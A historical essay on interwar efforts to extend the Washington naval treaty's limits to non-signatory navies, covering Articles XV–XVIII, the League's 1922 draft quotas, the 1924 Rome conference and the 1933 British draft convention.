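# Attempts to extend interwar naval limits to non-signatory navies, 1924–1937

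## The 1922 Washington treaty and the navies outside it

Between the two world wars the leading naval powers limited their fleets by treaty. The first treaty, signed in Washington on 6 February 1922, bound the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Every other state with a navy, except Germany, remained free to build as it liked. Over the next fifteen years diplomats tried several times to limit the navies of some of the states outside the treaty, through a League of Nations meeting of experts in Rome in 1924, bargains between neighbouring navies, and agreements that Britain signed with Germany and the Soviet Union in 1937. Most of these attempts used the Washington treaty's units and definitions. The Washington treaty itself made a similar attempt in four short articles on the building and transfer of warships, which affected states that had not signed it.

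### What the five powers accepted

By late 1921 the victors of the First World War were racing one another to build capital ships, the heavy-gunned battleships and battlecruisers by which navies then measured their strength. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his report as New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922) counted fifteen American capital ships under construction and fourteen Japanese ones under construction or ready to begin. Britain was preparing four more, each of nearly 50,000 tons and costing about £10 million. Salmond saw the treaty mainly as a financial measure and warned his government not to read any promise of peace into it.

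The five powers abandoned these programmes and agreed to a fixed total for each fleet. By Salmond's count, the United States gave up thirty ships built or under construction, Britain twenty and Japan eighteen. France and Italy did not have to destroy any ships immediately.

| Power | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Their tonnage | Ceiling on replacement tonnage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 |
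| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 |

The last column shows what people call "the Washington ratio", 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. The fleets of 1922 did not match it exactly, because the limits applied to the ships that would replace them. With a few exceptions, chiefly two new British ships, the three largest navies could not lay down capital ships until late 1931. France and Italy could start in 1927. The British and American fleets would shrink to fifteen capital ships each by 1942, and the Japanese fleet to nine.

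Salmond listed the principles on which the powers might have divided the tonnage. Division by need would have given Britain more than the United States, and division by financial capacity would have done the reverse. The conference instead used the status quo basis, which set each state's quota by the approximate strength of its existing fleet. In a telegram among the U.S. State Department's papers, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, defended this basis against Japanese claims to a larger share. Counting existing ships and work already done on unfinished ones, he put Japan nearer to 5 against America's 10 than to the 6 on offer. He argued that a higher figure based on "general assumptions of national needs" would restart competitive building.

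Basing limits on existing fleets is hard to fault as a negotiating position, because delegates can count ships but have no agreed way to measure needs. But the rule favours countries that have already built their fleets, and it would look much less neutral to a government whose fleet was old, sunk, or not yet built.

### Terms of measurement

The American government printed the treaty in its series of diplomatic papers, Foreign Relations of the United States, as *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922). The treaty's definitions are near the end of its technical chapter, and later agreements relied heavily on them.

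Among ships built after the treaty, a capital ship is any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. Because either test is enough, the definition includes ships unsuited to a line of battle. Sweden had just finished three coast-defence ships of roughly 7,000 tons with 11-inch guns, and a new ship of the same design would have counted as a capital ship.

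The treaty measured ships by standard displacement, which is the weight of a ship complete, crewed and ready for sea, with ammunition, stores, provisions and drinking water on board, but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers). The ton is the British ton of 2,240 pounds. Leaving out fuel suited navies that had to cross oceans, since a large fuel load did not count toward the limit. Comparisons between the older fleets are only rough, because ships already complete kept whatever tonnage their governments had assigned them, and the French and Italian lists are in metric tons.

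Naval negotiators came to distinguish two kinds of limit. A quantitative limit caps the total tonnage or number of ships a navy may have, as Article IV did for capital ships. A qualitative limit caps the size and guns of each ship. Under Articles V and VI, no capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. Aircraft carriers were subject to both kinds of limit. Cruisers had only a qualitative limit, of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, so a signatory could build any number of them. Submarines and destroyers were in practice free of both. The distinction matters for navies outside the treaty because the treaty placed only qualitative limits on them.

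### The navies left out

In his opening speech, printed in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Hughes explained why only five powers were invited to discuss limiting armament. He said President Harding would have liked to invite every power, but practical needs came first, and the five "control in the main the armament of the world." Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal also came to Washington, but only to discuss the Pacific and the Far East, and they had no seat on the naval committee.

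The claim was fair for capital ships. The table below shows the approximate position in 1922. A dreadnought is a battleship of the type Britain introduced in 1906, with a main armament entirely of heavy guns; a pre-dreadnought is a battleship of the older type.

| Navy | Capital ships, about 1922 | Builder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spain | 3 small dreadnoughts | Spanish yard at Ferrol, with British help |
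| Argentina | 2 dreadnoughts | American yards |
| Brazil | 2 dreadnoughts | British yards |
| Chile | 1 dreadnought | British yard |
| Turkey | 1 battlecruiser, damaged | German yard |
| Greece | 2 pre-dreadnoughts | American yard; bought second-hand in 1914 |
| Soviet Russia | 4 dreadnoughts in the Baltic, one burnt out | Russian yards |
| Germany | Pre-dreadnoughts only | German yards |

Excluding Germany, Russia and Greece's old ships, the navies outside the treaty had nine modern capital ships totalling about 190,000 tons, while the five signatories had seventy totalling nearly 1.8 million tons. Several smaller navies, including the Swedish and Dutch, also had coast-defence ships with guns above 8 inches.

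Germany was a separate case because the 1919 Treaty of Versailles already limited its navy. The treaty allowed it six old battleships in service, limited any replacement to 10,000 tons, and prohibited submarines. These terms were far tighter than any the victors accepted for themselves, and Germany had no say in them. While the treaty remained in force, the Washington powers had no reason to bargain with Germany over battleships.

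Soviet Russia was outside the treaty for different reasons. The United States did not recognise its government, and nobody had invited it. Revolution and civil war had left most of its fleet unfit for sea, and White Russian crews had taken a fifth dreadnought from the Black Sea to Bizerta in Tunisia, where France interned it. On the status quo basis, Russia's quota would have been small. Yet unlike countries such as Chile, which bought their dreadnoughts abroad, Russia had built dreadnoughts in its own yards before the revolution and might do so again.

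### A treaty without a door

No article of the naval treaty allowed another state to accede, and Article XXIV provides only for ratification by the five governments. The British edition, the Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), dates the exchange of ratifications, which brought the treaty into force, to 17 August 1923.

The treaty on fleets does not invite other states to join, although its drafters knew about accession clauses. On the same day, 6 February 1922, the same five powers signed a treaty on submarine warfare and poison gas, which Salmond prints in full. Article VII of that treaty required the United States to send a copy to every non-signatory and invite it to adhere, which any state could do by depositing a document in Washington. The two treaties on China signed that day contain similar invitations.

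The likely reason is that an open invitation would not have settled how much tonnage each new member could have. A government can join a ban on poison gas by declaring that it accepts the ban, but to join a treaty of tonnage limits it needs a figure of its own, which has to be negotiated first. Other governments have an interest in that figure, as France would in Spain's, and Greece and Italy would in Turkey's.

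The five signatories also left themselves little protection if an outsider began a serious naval build-up. The treaty had no escape clause allowing a party to exceed its quota in response. Under Article XXI, a worried signatory could call the other four to a conference, but any change to the limits required mutual agreement. Article XXII let a power suspend most of its obligations only in wartime. In peacetime, a signatory facing a neighbour's build-up could therefore ask for relief but had no right to it, so the five had a direct interest in what other navies ordered.

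### How a small navy got a battleship

Most countries outside the treaty could not build a capital ship. The South American purchases before the First World War show how much such countries depended on foreign suppliers.

Brazil began the sequence by ordering three dreadnoughts from British builders. In 1907 it became the third country to have one under construction, ahead of Germany, France and Japan. Armstrong Whitworth built the *Minas Geraes* on the Tyne, and Vickers built its sister at Barrow. The order alarmed Argentina and Chile. Argentina ordered two dreadnoughts from two American yards in 1910, and Chile ordered two larger ships from Armstrong in 1911.

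American diplomats had first pressed Brazil to cancel the ships. The Baron of Rio Branco, the Brazilian foreign minister, replied that giving way would leave Brazil as powerless as Cuba, whose constitution allowed the United States to intervene there, and Brazil went ahead with the ships. The builders' governments could have stopped them by refusing to allow their construction, but Britain had little wish to refuse. Much of the British Admiralty liked export orders, provided the customer was unlikely to become an enemy, because they expanded Britain's building capacity at foreign buyers' expense.

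Whether the ships were delivered depended on the supplying country's position. Brazil's third ship, the *Rio de Janeiro*, was on the slip at Newcastle when money ran short and larger designs surpassed it. Brazil sold it to the Ottoman Empire in December 1913. In August 1914, when the ship was nearly finished, Britain seized it and commissioned it as HMS *Agincourt*. A month later Britain bought the more nearly complete of Chile's two battleships, which served through the war as HMS *Canada*. Chile got it back only in April 1920, as the *Almirante Latorre*. The second Chilean hull eventually became a British aircraft carrier. Argentina received both of its ships, in 1914 and 1915, because the United States was neutral.

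### Articles XV to XVIII, clause by clause

The original American proposal would have taken full advantage of this dependence. The version that Harding and Hughes published would have barred the parties from building warships for foreign customers, transferring them to other navies, or buying them abroad. That would have frozen every navy without its own yard. The conference kept the ban on transfers but replaced the ban on building for foreign customers with a much weaker provision.

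Under Article XV, no warship built within a signatory's jurisdiction for a non-signatory could exceed the displacement and armament limits on the signatories' own ships of the same type. A battleship built for Chile, for example, could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The terms for aircraft carriers were slightly stricter for non-signatories, since a carrier built for one could not exceed 27,000 tons, while each signatory could build two of up to 33,000 tons.

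Judging by past orders, Article XV hardly constrained anybody. Every capital ship that a South American navy had ordered would have been legal under it. The *Almirante Latorre* displaced 28,600 tons and carried 14-inch guns. The largest ship that Brazil had planned, the *Riachuelo*, cancelled because of the war before work began, would have displaced about 30,000 tons and carried 15-inch guns. Those tonnages predate the treaty's method of measuring displacement, but both are far enough below the limit that the difference doesn't matter.

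The article also did not limit how many ships could be ordered. The quotas in Article IV applied to the five powers' own fleets, so a battleship that Armstrong built for Argentina would not have counted toward any quota, and Argentina could lawfully have ordered as many as it could afford.

The cruiser limit was weaker still. According to Salmond's summary, the signatories would not allow any cruiser above 10,000 tons or with guns above 8 inches to be built in their territory for another power. But the treaty defined a ship that exceeded either limit as a capital ship. A signatory's 12,000-ton cruiser would therefore have counted against its battleship quota. An outsider had no quota, so on a literal reading its 12,000-ton cruiser was a small capital ship and therefore lawful.

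Article XVI required a signatory whose yards took a foreign order for a warship to promptly tell the other four the dates of the contract and the keel-laying. The signatory also had to give them the ship's standard displacement, length, beam and draught, and to repeat these particulars at completion. The rule covered warships of every size, so it gave the five a fairly full register of what outsiders were buying from them. Oddly, the particulars did not include guns, although Article XV limited them, and the information went only to the other signatories. If Brazil ordered a ship in Newcastle, Britain had to tell Japan but not Argentina. Notice was due only after the contract was signed, so this was not advance notification in the later sense of a duty to announce ships before building them.

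**Article XVII** responded to Britain's seizure in August 1914 of warships being built in its yards for foreign navies, including the former *Rio de Janeiro*. It barred a signatory at war from using as a warship any vessel under construction in its territory for another power, or one finished there and not yet delivered. The drafters took this rule seriously enough to exempt it from Article XXII, so it still bound a belligerent that had suspended nearly all its other treaty obligations. It was the only one of the four clauses that offered customers anything, because it assured them that the builder's country would not take their ships for its own navy in wartime.

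Articles XV and XVII also protected the signatories from each other. When Brazil placed its first order, newspapers in several countries suspected that it was fronting for a great power that would take over the ships on completion. Under a quota system that rumour became a practical worry, since a signatory could have built surplus battleships in its own yards under a foreign name and taken them when war broke out. Article XV prevented such ships from being oversized, and Article XVII prevented the country building them from using them in war. Much of what looks like regulation of outsiders in these articles makes better sense as a safeguard against evasion among the five signatories.

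The promise was never tested in war. The treaty had lapsed by 1939, when Britain took over six destroyers that its yards were building for Brazil.

Under Article XVIII, each signatory agreed not to give, sell or otherwise transfer any warship in a way that might let it join a foreign navy. The treaty's scrapping rules already required the United States, Britain and Japan to sink their surplus battleships, break them up or convert them to targets. Article XVIII also covered every other warship, including cruisers and destroyers that were not subject to the scrapping rules. Greece had bought its two battleships from the United States Navy in 1914, and Chile had bought back the *Almirante Latorre* from the Royal Navy in 1920. Neither purchase would have been possible after ratification, which came eighteen months after signature. The conference had foreseen the risk that signatories would sell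 off ships in the interval. The papers that the U.S. Naval War College (1921) collected include a separate resolution on selling ships before the treaty took effect.

This was the article with real effect. It required little of the signatories, could be applied without judging a ship's size or type, and removed the cheapest way for a poor state to acquire a large ship.

### Where the control ran out

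Brazil and Chile both planned more dreadnoughts after the war, but neither built any. Cost explains this more than the treaty does. Any navy with the money could still buy new ships within the 35,000-ton ceiling, but battleships had become ruinously expensive even for the great powers. Article XVIII probably had a small effect.

Article XV applied only to ships built "within the jurisdiction" of a signatory, so it did not restrict non-signatories that built their own. Sweden built its coast-defence ships in Gothenburg and Malmö and armed them with guns from the Swedish manufacturer Bofors. No clause signed in Washington would have prevented Sweden from building a 40,000-ton battleship, or Soviet Russia from doing the same once its yards recovered.

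Spain built its three dreadnoughts at Ferrol, so it appeared self-sufficient. But the company that built them had British armament firms among its shareholders and relied on British designs and materials. The last ship was not complete until 1921 because Britain kept its steel and guns for its own use during the war. British suppliers therefore had considerable power over Spanish battleship building, but the treaty made no use of it. Articles XV and XVI cover ships constructed in a signatory's territory and leave out guns, armour plate, engines, drawings and engineers sent abroad, although these were often the harder things for a small country to produce.

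A navy outside the treaty could also order a ship from a yard in another non-signatory country. Before the war Greece had ordered a battleship, the *Salamis*, from the Vulcan company in Hamburg, with its main guns to come from Bethlehem Steel in the United States. The war stopped work, Bethlehem sold the guns to Britain, and in 1922 the unfinished hull was still in Germany. Nothing in the Washington treaty would have prevented the Hamburg yard from completing the ship, or Bethlehem from supplying a second set of guns. The obstacle was the Treaty of Versailles, which forbade Germany to make or export war material for foreign buyers. The five signatories had a near-monopoly on battleships for export in 1922, but it depended partly on a peace settlement that Germany had good reason to want undone.

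The five signatories had limited only the size of warships built in their own territory for non-signatories. To limit how many ships a non-signatory owned, they needed its signature, and before asking for that they would have to decide what limit to propose.

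## Quotas based on present strength: the League draft, the Rome conference and the 1933 plan

The League of Nations, founded in 1920 to settle disputes and reduce armaments, was the first body to try to set quotas for navies outside the Washington treaty. Every member sat in its Assembly, while a smaller Council, with permanent seats for Britain, France, Italy and Japan, ran its business most of the year. The United States, Germany, Turkey and Soviet Russia were not then members. In July 1922 a few naval officers advising the League drafted a treaty for nine more countries, with quotas based on existing strength, the principle Hughes had defended at Washington.

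### Who gains and who loses from present strength

On a status quo basis, a state's quota is the tonnage it has on a chosen date, or a fixed fraction of it. In 1922 Argentina's two dreadnoughts came to about 56,000 tons, Brazil's two to about 39,000 and Chile's one to about 29,000, a ratio of roughly 10:7:5. Cutting all three by the same percentage would have left that ratio unchanged.

The rule avoids arguments about need. It also appeals to a treaty's founders, who already have the largest fleets, because it preserves their lead. It suited the five Washington powers particularly well. If an outsider began to build in peacetime, they could call a conference to reconsider their own limits, but could raise them only by mutual agreement. A freeze on outsiders' fleets would spare the five that problem without requiring them to give up any ships.

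Quotas based on present strength penalize countries whose fleets happen to be small on the chosen date. Chile had only one of the two battleships it had ordered before the war, because Britain had bought the hull of the other during the war and kept it. A quota based on Chile's fleet would have made the effect of that purchase permanent. Spain's fleet shrank after the League's officers had finished their work, when the dreadnought *España* ran aground near Melilla, on the Moroccan coast, in August 1923 and never returned to service.

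Quotas based on present strength were hardest on new states. Poland had regained its independence in 1918 and had no capital ships, so a strict status quo rule would have given it a quota of zero. When the Assembly discussed the scheme in September 1922, the Polish delegate argued that nobody could expect a country that had only just come into existence to promise never to have a navy. The Brazilian delegate made a similar reservation, citing Brazil's enormous coastline and how much the country had yet to develop.

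The League's own advisers had recognised this problem in military spending. In 1922 the Assembly had recommended that certain European states cut their military spending to its 1913 level. The Temporary Mixed Commission, a League body of politicians, officers and labour representatives who sat in a personal capacity, doubted that this was wise. In the League of Nations' *Report of the Temporary Mixed Commission for the Reduction of Armaments* (1923), it objected that some countries' 1913 budgets had matched their security needs far more closely than others' had, and that the war had changed Europe too much for pre-war figures to serve as a guide. Only the first objection applies to the fleets of 1922. Yet in February 1923 the commission asked the Council to consider extending the naval scheme, which used the same kind of baseline, to countries outside the League.

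### Nine quotas in six days

The idea of extending the Washington treaty through the League came from Rear-Admiral Segrave, a British member of the Temporary Mixed Commission. According to the League of Nations' monthly summary for July 1922, his colleagues agreed with the general idea and asked for a technical study before the end of the month. The Council approved the request on 20 July. Two days later the naval section of the Permanent Advisory Commission, a second League body made up of officers from the states on the Council, met in Geneva. By 27 July it had produced a draft convention.

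The officers came from four signatories of the Washington treaty (Britain, France, Italy and Japan) and two non-signatories, Brazil and Spain. A Spanish admiral, the Marquis de Magaz, chaired the group. The officers drafted quotas for nine countries, seven of which were not represented. The League described the results as tentative and stressed that none of the officers could commit a government.

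*Experts Have Tentative Plan*, an American newspaper report on the draft, describes its central provision, Article 4, which limited the total tonnage of replacement capital ships each country could build, measured in standard displacement as at Washington. The nine countries were Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Denmark, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Brazil's limit was 45,000 tons, roughly the combined tonnage of its two dreadnoughts and two small coast-defence ships from the 1890s. Segrave's proposal covered only members of the League, so the list left out Turkey and Soviet Russia, although both owned capital ships.

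According to a note beneath the article, the officers had followed the status quo principle strictly. Most of them were unhappy with the result and drew the Council's attention to the inequality between Argentina, Brazil and Chile. They thought these three countries should logically have equivalent forces, each with less than 80,000 tons of capital ships.

The three countries could have become equal if Argentina had scrapped about half of its dreadnought tonnage to match Chile, or if Chile and Brazil had received the right to build. The officers evidently had the second option in mind, because a ceiling just under 80,000 tons was well above the dreadnought tonnage of any of the three. In the same document, they applied the rule to nine countries and recommended abandoning it for three of them.

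### Members only, or every state

In September 1922 the Assembly asked the Council to call an international conference as soon as possible and to invite "all States, whether Members of the League or not". It asked the conference to give due consideration to special cases, including those of new states. The Assembly thus accommodated the Polish and Brazilian reservations without specifying how the conference should treat these cases.

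The Council accepted the idea of a conference early in 1923 but left open whether to invite states outside the League. It postponed the conference because not all the signatories had ratified the Washington treaty and an inter-American conference that would discuss armaments was about to open in Santiago. The Council planned to hold its own conference in Geneva after the Santiago conference closed. The agenda for Geneva referred only to non-signatories that belonged to the League. It also included accession to the Washington treaty on submarines and poison gas, which, unlike the treaty on fleets, any state could join.

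In March 1923, Ronald McNeill, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that the League would tell non-members the date of the conference (Hansard, 1923). When an MP asked why, McNeill replied that they could then apply to attend, and the League would consider the application. This was much less open than the Assembly's invitation. The Council took up the question of non-members again in April and July 1923 and postponed it both times.

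The hesitation was probably about Soviet Russia, whose government several members of the Council did not yet recognise. But a conference without it could hardly have settled anything in the Baltic. Sweden's view of a safe quota depended on what the Russian fleet might become, as did Denmark's to a lesser degree. Greece had the same difficulty with Turkey. If the League limited only its own members, their most likely opponents would remain free to build, which was the position the five Washington signatories were trying to escape.

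To get round the problem, the League arranged for naval experts to discuss the figures before a conference of governments met. An expert could attend without anyone having to decide whether to recognise his government. In its summary for January 1924, the League of Nations (1924) announced that the naval section would meet in Rome on 14 February to discuss states outside the Washington treaty, whether or not they belonged to the League. Soviet Russia had agreed to send a delegate. The choice of Rome probably helped, since the Soviet government was boycotting Switzerland over the assassination of one of its envoys, Vatslav Vorovsky, in Lausanne in May 1923 and the killer's acquittal by a Swiss jury.

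### Seventeen delegations at Rome

The Rome conference sat from 14 to 25 February 1924. The League of Nations named delegates from seventeen states. Ten belonged to the naval section by right: Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Czechoslovakia, France, Italy, Japan, Spain, Sweden and Uruguay. The other seven sent experts because they owned capital ships and the League had invited them: Argentina, Chile, Denmark, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway and Soviet Russia.

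The membership was an odd mixture for a conference on battleships. Czechoslovakia, which had no coast, attended because it had a seat on the Council, and sent an army major. Belgium sent a lieutenant-general. Turkey, which owned a battlecruiser, was absent, as was Germany, whose fleet the Treaty of Versailles already limited. The League's list includes no delegate from the United States, which had proposed the Washington limits, although the American minister in Berne, Joseph Grew, had attended a meeting of the Temporary Mixed Commission earlier that month to discuss the arms trade.

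The American magazine TIME counted sixteen powers at Rome instead of seventeen. The difference may come from Czechoslovakia, which took its seat on the Permanent Advisory Commission only on 6 February. Without Czechoslovakia, the League's January list also has sixteen powers.

Argentina's attendance is harder to establish. The League listed Captain Jorge Games as its expert, but the Auckland Star's *Conference on Naval Strength* (1924) reported that Argentina had no official representative. Both may be right, since Games could have attended as a technical adviser without authority to speak for his government. The League itself placed him among the experts "co-operating" with its naval section. In that case, Argentina's reported quota was a figure that others thought suitable for it.

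The experts began with figures from the non-signatories, whose delegates each stated the tonnage they considered compatible, from a technical point of view, with their country's security. Each delegate also gave his opinion on a naval holiday, a period in which no country would start building new capital ships.

This procedure differed from the one at Washington, where Hughes had opened by naming the ships that each of the three largest navies should scrap. Anyone who wanted more had to argue against an existing figure. The delegates at Rome had the 1922 draft, but they were answering a question about security, and a navy's present strength is an answer to that only if its government already thinks the fleet is adequate. The question also went to naval officers, who had professional reasons to ask for more ships and would not have to find the money for them.

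The Soviet delegate, Yevgeny Berens, attracted particular attention. TIME described him as a typical aristocrat of the Tsarist regime who spoke fluent French and took great interest in the League. He told the conference that limits were all right for the United States, England and Japan. He claimed a battle fleet for Russia that would have been larger than Japan's, on the grounds that Russia had several separate seas.

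After a general exchange of views, the experts appointed a committee of five to summarise the delegates' opinions in a report for the Council, using the 1922 draft as a basis. The Dutch admiral represented northern Europe, the Brazilian member South America and the Spanish member the Mediterranean, while the French and Italian members represented the Washington signatories. Soviet Russia had no member of its own on the committee, though the Dutch admiral may have represented it as part of northern Europe.

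### The reported quotas

The experts met in private, and the figures reached the public through newspapers. The fullest set is in the Auckland Star, whose London correspondent relied on newspapers that he considered well informed and that mostly agreed with one another. He wrote on 23 February, two days before the conference closed, so the figures may describe a late stage of the discussion and not its final result.

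The tonnages of existing ships in the table below are approximate, and most predate the treaty's method of measuring displacement. They give a rough idea of the 1922 draft's quotas because the draft followed present strength, although Brazil's 45,000 tons suggests that the officers also counted some older armoured ships.

| State | Main armoured ships, early 1924 | Approximate tonnage | Quota reported from Rome |
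| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | 4 coast-defence ships | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Denmark | 4 coast-defence ships | 15,000 | 18,000 |
| Netherlands | 4 coast-defence ships | 22,000 | 26,000 |
| Sweden | Coast-defence ships, 3 of them modern | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Argentina | 2 dreadnoughts | 56,000 | 80,000 |
| Brazil | 2 dreadnoughts | 39,000 | 80,000 |
| Chile | 1 dreadnought | 29,000 | 80,000 |
| Spain | 2 dreadnoughts, after the loss of a third | 31,000 | 80,000 or 83,000 |

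The Auckland Star reported that Sweden was the only northern country that accepted its present tonnage, while Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands asked for and obtained increases. Sweden was the strongest of the four, so a freeze would have preserved its lead over its neighbours. The report of increases fits the Danish and Dutch fleets, but Norway's figure is about what its four old coast-defence ships already displaced, so any increase there must have been small.

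The South American figures rose much more. Brazil's reported quota was nearly 80 per cent above its ceiling in the 1922 draft, and Chile's was almost three times the tonnage of its one dreadnought. Together, Argentina, Brazil and Chile could have had 240,000 tons, about twice the dreadnought tonnage they owned. For comparison, the Washington treaty allowed France and Italy 175,000 tons each.

The figure of 80,000 comes from a note to the 1922 draft, in which most of the officers who wrote the draft suggested equality among the three at just under that level. By 1924 this suggestion had apparently replaced the quotas in the article. Equality is easier to agree on when everyone is raised to the same level, since no delegate has to justify scrapping a battleship to his own country. But it meant that a conference on limiting navies was offering Brazil and Chile the right to build.

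The same correspondent reported that both countries would begin building 35,000 tons in three years' time while scrapping some of their old ships. That would have been 1927, when France and Italy could also start new capital ships. If the 35,000 tons was for each country, it was enough for one battleship of the largest size the Washington treaty allowed. The plan therefore included a short naval holiday, but neither country was building a capital ship in 1924, and it is doubtful whether either could have afforded one before 1927.

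A ceiling above present strength can still be useful because it lets neighbours know the largest fleet they might face. It would also have ruled out a third maximum-size battleship for Argentina, Brazil or Chile. But a navy might treat its quota as an entitlement and use it to ask its parliament for money. A Chilean admiral with a treaty right to 80,000 tons would have had a better argument for a second battleship.

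In two other cases present strength had no influence. Greece obtained a promise of equality with Turkey, which was not present to state a figure. Soviet Russia asked for 490,000 tons according to the Auckland Star and 400,000 according to Reuter, the news agency. Even the lower figure is well above Japan's ceiling of 315,000. The Auckland Star reported that the conference declined to deal with the Russian fleet, which left no fixed Russian tonnage in the Baltic to compare the northern quotas with.

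### A unanimous report and a Spanish withdrawal

The League of Nations recorded that the conference unanimously approved the committee's report for transmission to the Council. Reuter's correspondent in Rome found this hard to believe. His telegram of 27 February, printed in the Hawera & Normanby Star as *Naval Conference* (1924), contrasted the official declaration of unanimity with reports of dissension among the delegates. According to Reuter, the Spanish delegate had published a statement, despite a semi-official denial, saying he had withdrawn because he could not get general support for 105,000 tons instead of the 83,000 offered. The Soviet delegate had insisted on his own tonnage and on closing the Baltic and the Dardanelles to all warships.

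The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The committee's job was to summarise the members' opinions, so a delegate could vote to send the report to Geneva while rejecting every quota in it. The vote is therefore not evidence that ten outsiders had accepted limits. If the Spanish delegate had already left, the remaining delegates could also have voted unanimously without him.

His withdrawal mattered more than the gap, which was only 22,000 tons. Spain had as much influence over the scheme as any outsider could expect, since it had chaired the group that wrote the 1922 draft and had a place on the committee that wrote the Rome report. It still objected in public, even though the scheme would have let it build far beyond its existing fleet.

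The Spanish case points to a difference between Rome and Washington in what states gained by accepting a quota. At Washington, the United States, Britain and Japan each got something in return. The United States defended the status quo as the basis for quotas but offered to give up thirty ships, which would spare Britain and Japan the cost of competing with them. The League's draft contained no further reductions by the signatories. An outsider that signed would give up complete freedom for a limit, and only a higher limit could make that attractive, so the rise in the quotas was to be expected.

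### Why no naval conference followed

The Council considered the report on 11 March 1924. By then Romania and Portugal had asked to take part in any later meeting. The Rome conference had covered only countries with capital ships, and neither of these had any, so their request raised the question Poland had asked in 1922 of what a treaty based on present strength would offer a navy that had not yet been built. The Council put off a detailed examination until its June session. It sent the report to every state, inside or outside the League, and asked for comments before June if possible. It would then decide whether to hold a second meeting of experts and when to hold the main conference.

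The British government was reluctant to discuss the results at home. On 13 March, Charles Ammon, a junior Admiralty minister, told the Commons that it would "scarcely be proper" to indicate the report's contents until the Council had published or considered it (Hansard, 1924). The Council had taken note of the report two days earlier and agreed to circulate it worldwide.

The June session did not lead to a second meeting of experts, and the separate League naval conference that TIME had expected in Geneva in 1925 never took place. According to the Evening Post's *The June Conference* (1924), the disarmament commission at Geneva agreed in late September to include navies instead in a general disarmament conference, which the League was planning for the following June.

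That conference was part of the Geneva Protocol, a draft treaty under which states would submit disputes to arbitration and help one another against aggressors. The protocol would take effect only after the conference agreed on a plan to reduce armaments, and the conference would go ahead only if enough governments ratified the protocol first. A quota for the Danish navy now depended on whether the great powers could agree about arbitration, sanctions and the French army. In March 1925 Britain's new Conservative government rejected the protocol, and the June conference never met.

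The merger with the larger conference was the immediate reason the plan lapsed. Governments do not usually merge a nearly finished agreement into a much harder negotiation, but the Rome experts had left little worth protecting. The Soviet quota was unsettled, the Spanish one was in open dispute, and Turkey had agreed to nothing. The South American quotas were too high to constrain anybody for years. The matter was also not urgent, because in 1924 no navy outside the treaty was actively building a capital ship.

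*British Disarmament Policy and the Rome Naval Conference, 1924* (Silverlock, 2003) treats the conference as an episode in British policy, and Britain was involved at almost every stage. A British admiral proposed the extension, and a British minister explained why non-members would have to apply. Rear-Admiral Aubrey Smith represented Britain at Rome, and a British decision ended the protocol. Britain had good reason to want limits on non-signatory navies, since it had accepted a fixed battle fleet and had interests on every ocean. But the League's scheme required no concession from Britain, and Britain gave it up with little visible regret.

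### The 1933 draft: a freeze with an end date

The League returned to the status quo basis nine years later. Its general disarmament conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, was close to failure when the British delegation proposed a complete treaty on 16 March 1933. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933) covers armies, aircraft and ships. Its naval chapter applies to every party, and one article deals specifically with navies outside the existing treaties.

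By then a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, had extended the quantitative limits on the United States, Britain and Japan from battleships and carriers to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy had signed only parts of it. Both treaties would expire at the end of 1936, and the British draft was meant to keep other navies roughly where they were until then.

The 1933 plan would have barred all parties from laying down or acquiring capital ships before the end of 1936, except that Italy could start one of up to 26,500 tons. The exception matched the *Dunkerque*, a battleship of that size that France had laid down in December 1932. The freeze was easier to defend than the quotas of 1922 because it would have stopped signatories and non-signatories at the same time. Germany, which had laid down three armoured ships with 11-inch guns since 1929, could not have started a fourth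 until 1937.

Article 29 set out the limits for navies outside the two treaties:

- They could not build or acquire any cruiser with guns above 6.1 inches.
- At the end of 1936, their completed tonnage of smaller-gunned cruisers, destroyers and submarines could not exceed a figure in an annex.
- They could lay down new ships in these classes only to replace ships that had passed a fixed age. They could, however, use the tonnage of old destroyers for small cruisers, or the reverse.

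The first of these rules favored the United States, Britain and Japan, which would keep the forces of 8-inch-gun cruisers they had built up under the 1930 treaty, while an outsider without any would have to wait. Read literally, the rule would even have stopped Spain from finishing two such cruisers that it had already launched, unless the conference had made an exception.

In the annexes, which the League of Nations printed a day later, the British delegation proposed that each state's quota be the tonnage its government had reported to the League, as reproduced in the *Armaments Year-Book* for 1932, minus certain exempt and special vessels. The delegation did not suggest any figures of its own. The exemption covered warships of 600 tons or less, as well as slow, lightly armed ships of up to 2,000 tons that carried no torpedoes, so a country could go on building patrol vessels without using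 up its quota.

The Council had authorised the yearbook in 1923 as an annual volume of military statistics, on the advice of the Temporary Mixed Commission, which hoped that open information would reduce suspicion between general staffs. Ten years later the British delegation wanted to turn those statistics into legal limits. This had a practical advantage over the procedure at Rome, because governments had already handed in their figures and could not raise them in reply to the proposal. The method would work less well a second time, because governments would know that their returns might become quotas and would have a reason to report every ship still afloat.

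The replacement rules did more than the totals to keep navies at their existing strength. A destroyer laid down after 1920 would become old enough to replace sixteen years after its completion, and a submarine after thirteen. The owner could lay down the new ship at most two years before the year in which a destroyer reached that age, or three years before for a submarine. A navy with recent ships could therefore build almost nothing before 1937, while one with old ships could replace them but not add to its total.

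The British draft also addressed the complaint that a status quo rule makes inferiority permanent. Article 31 stated that the convention established "no permanent ratio in any category of ship" and would not prejudice any party's position at the next negotiation. Article 32 provided for that negotiation, a conference in 1935 of all the parties that had navies. An outsider would therefore have to accept its present fleet size for less than four years, without agreeing that it was the right size.

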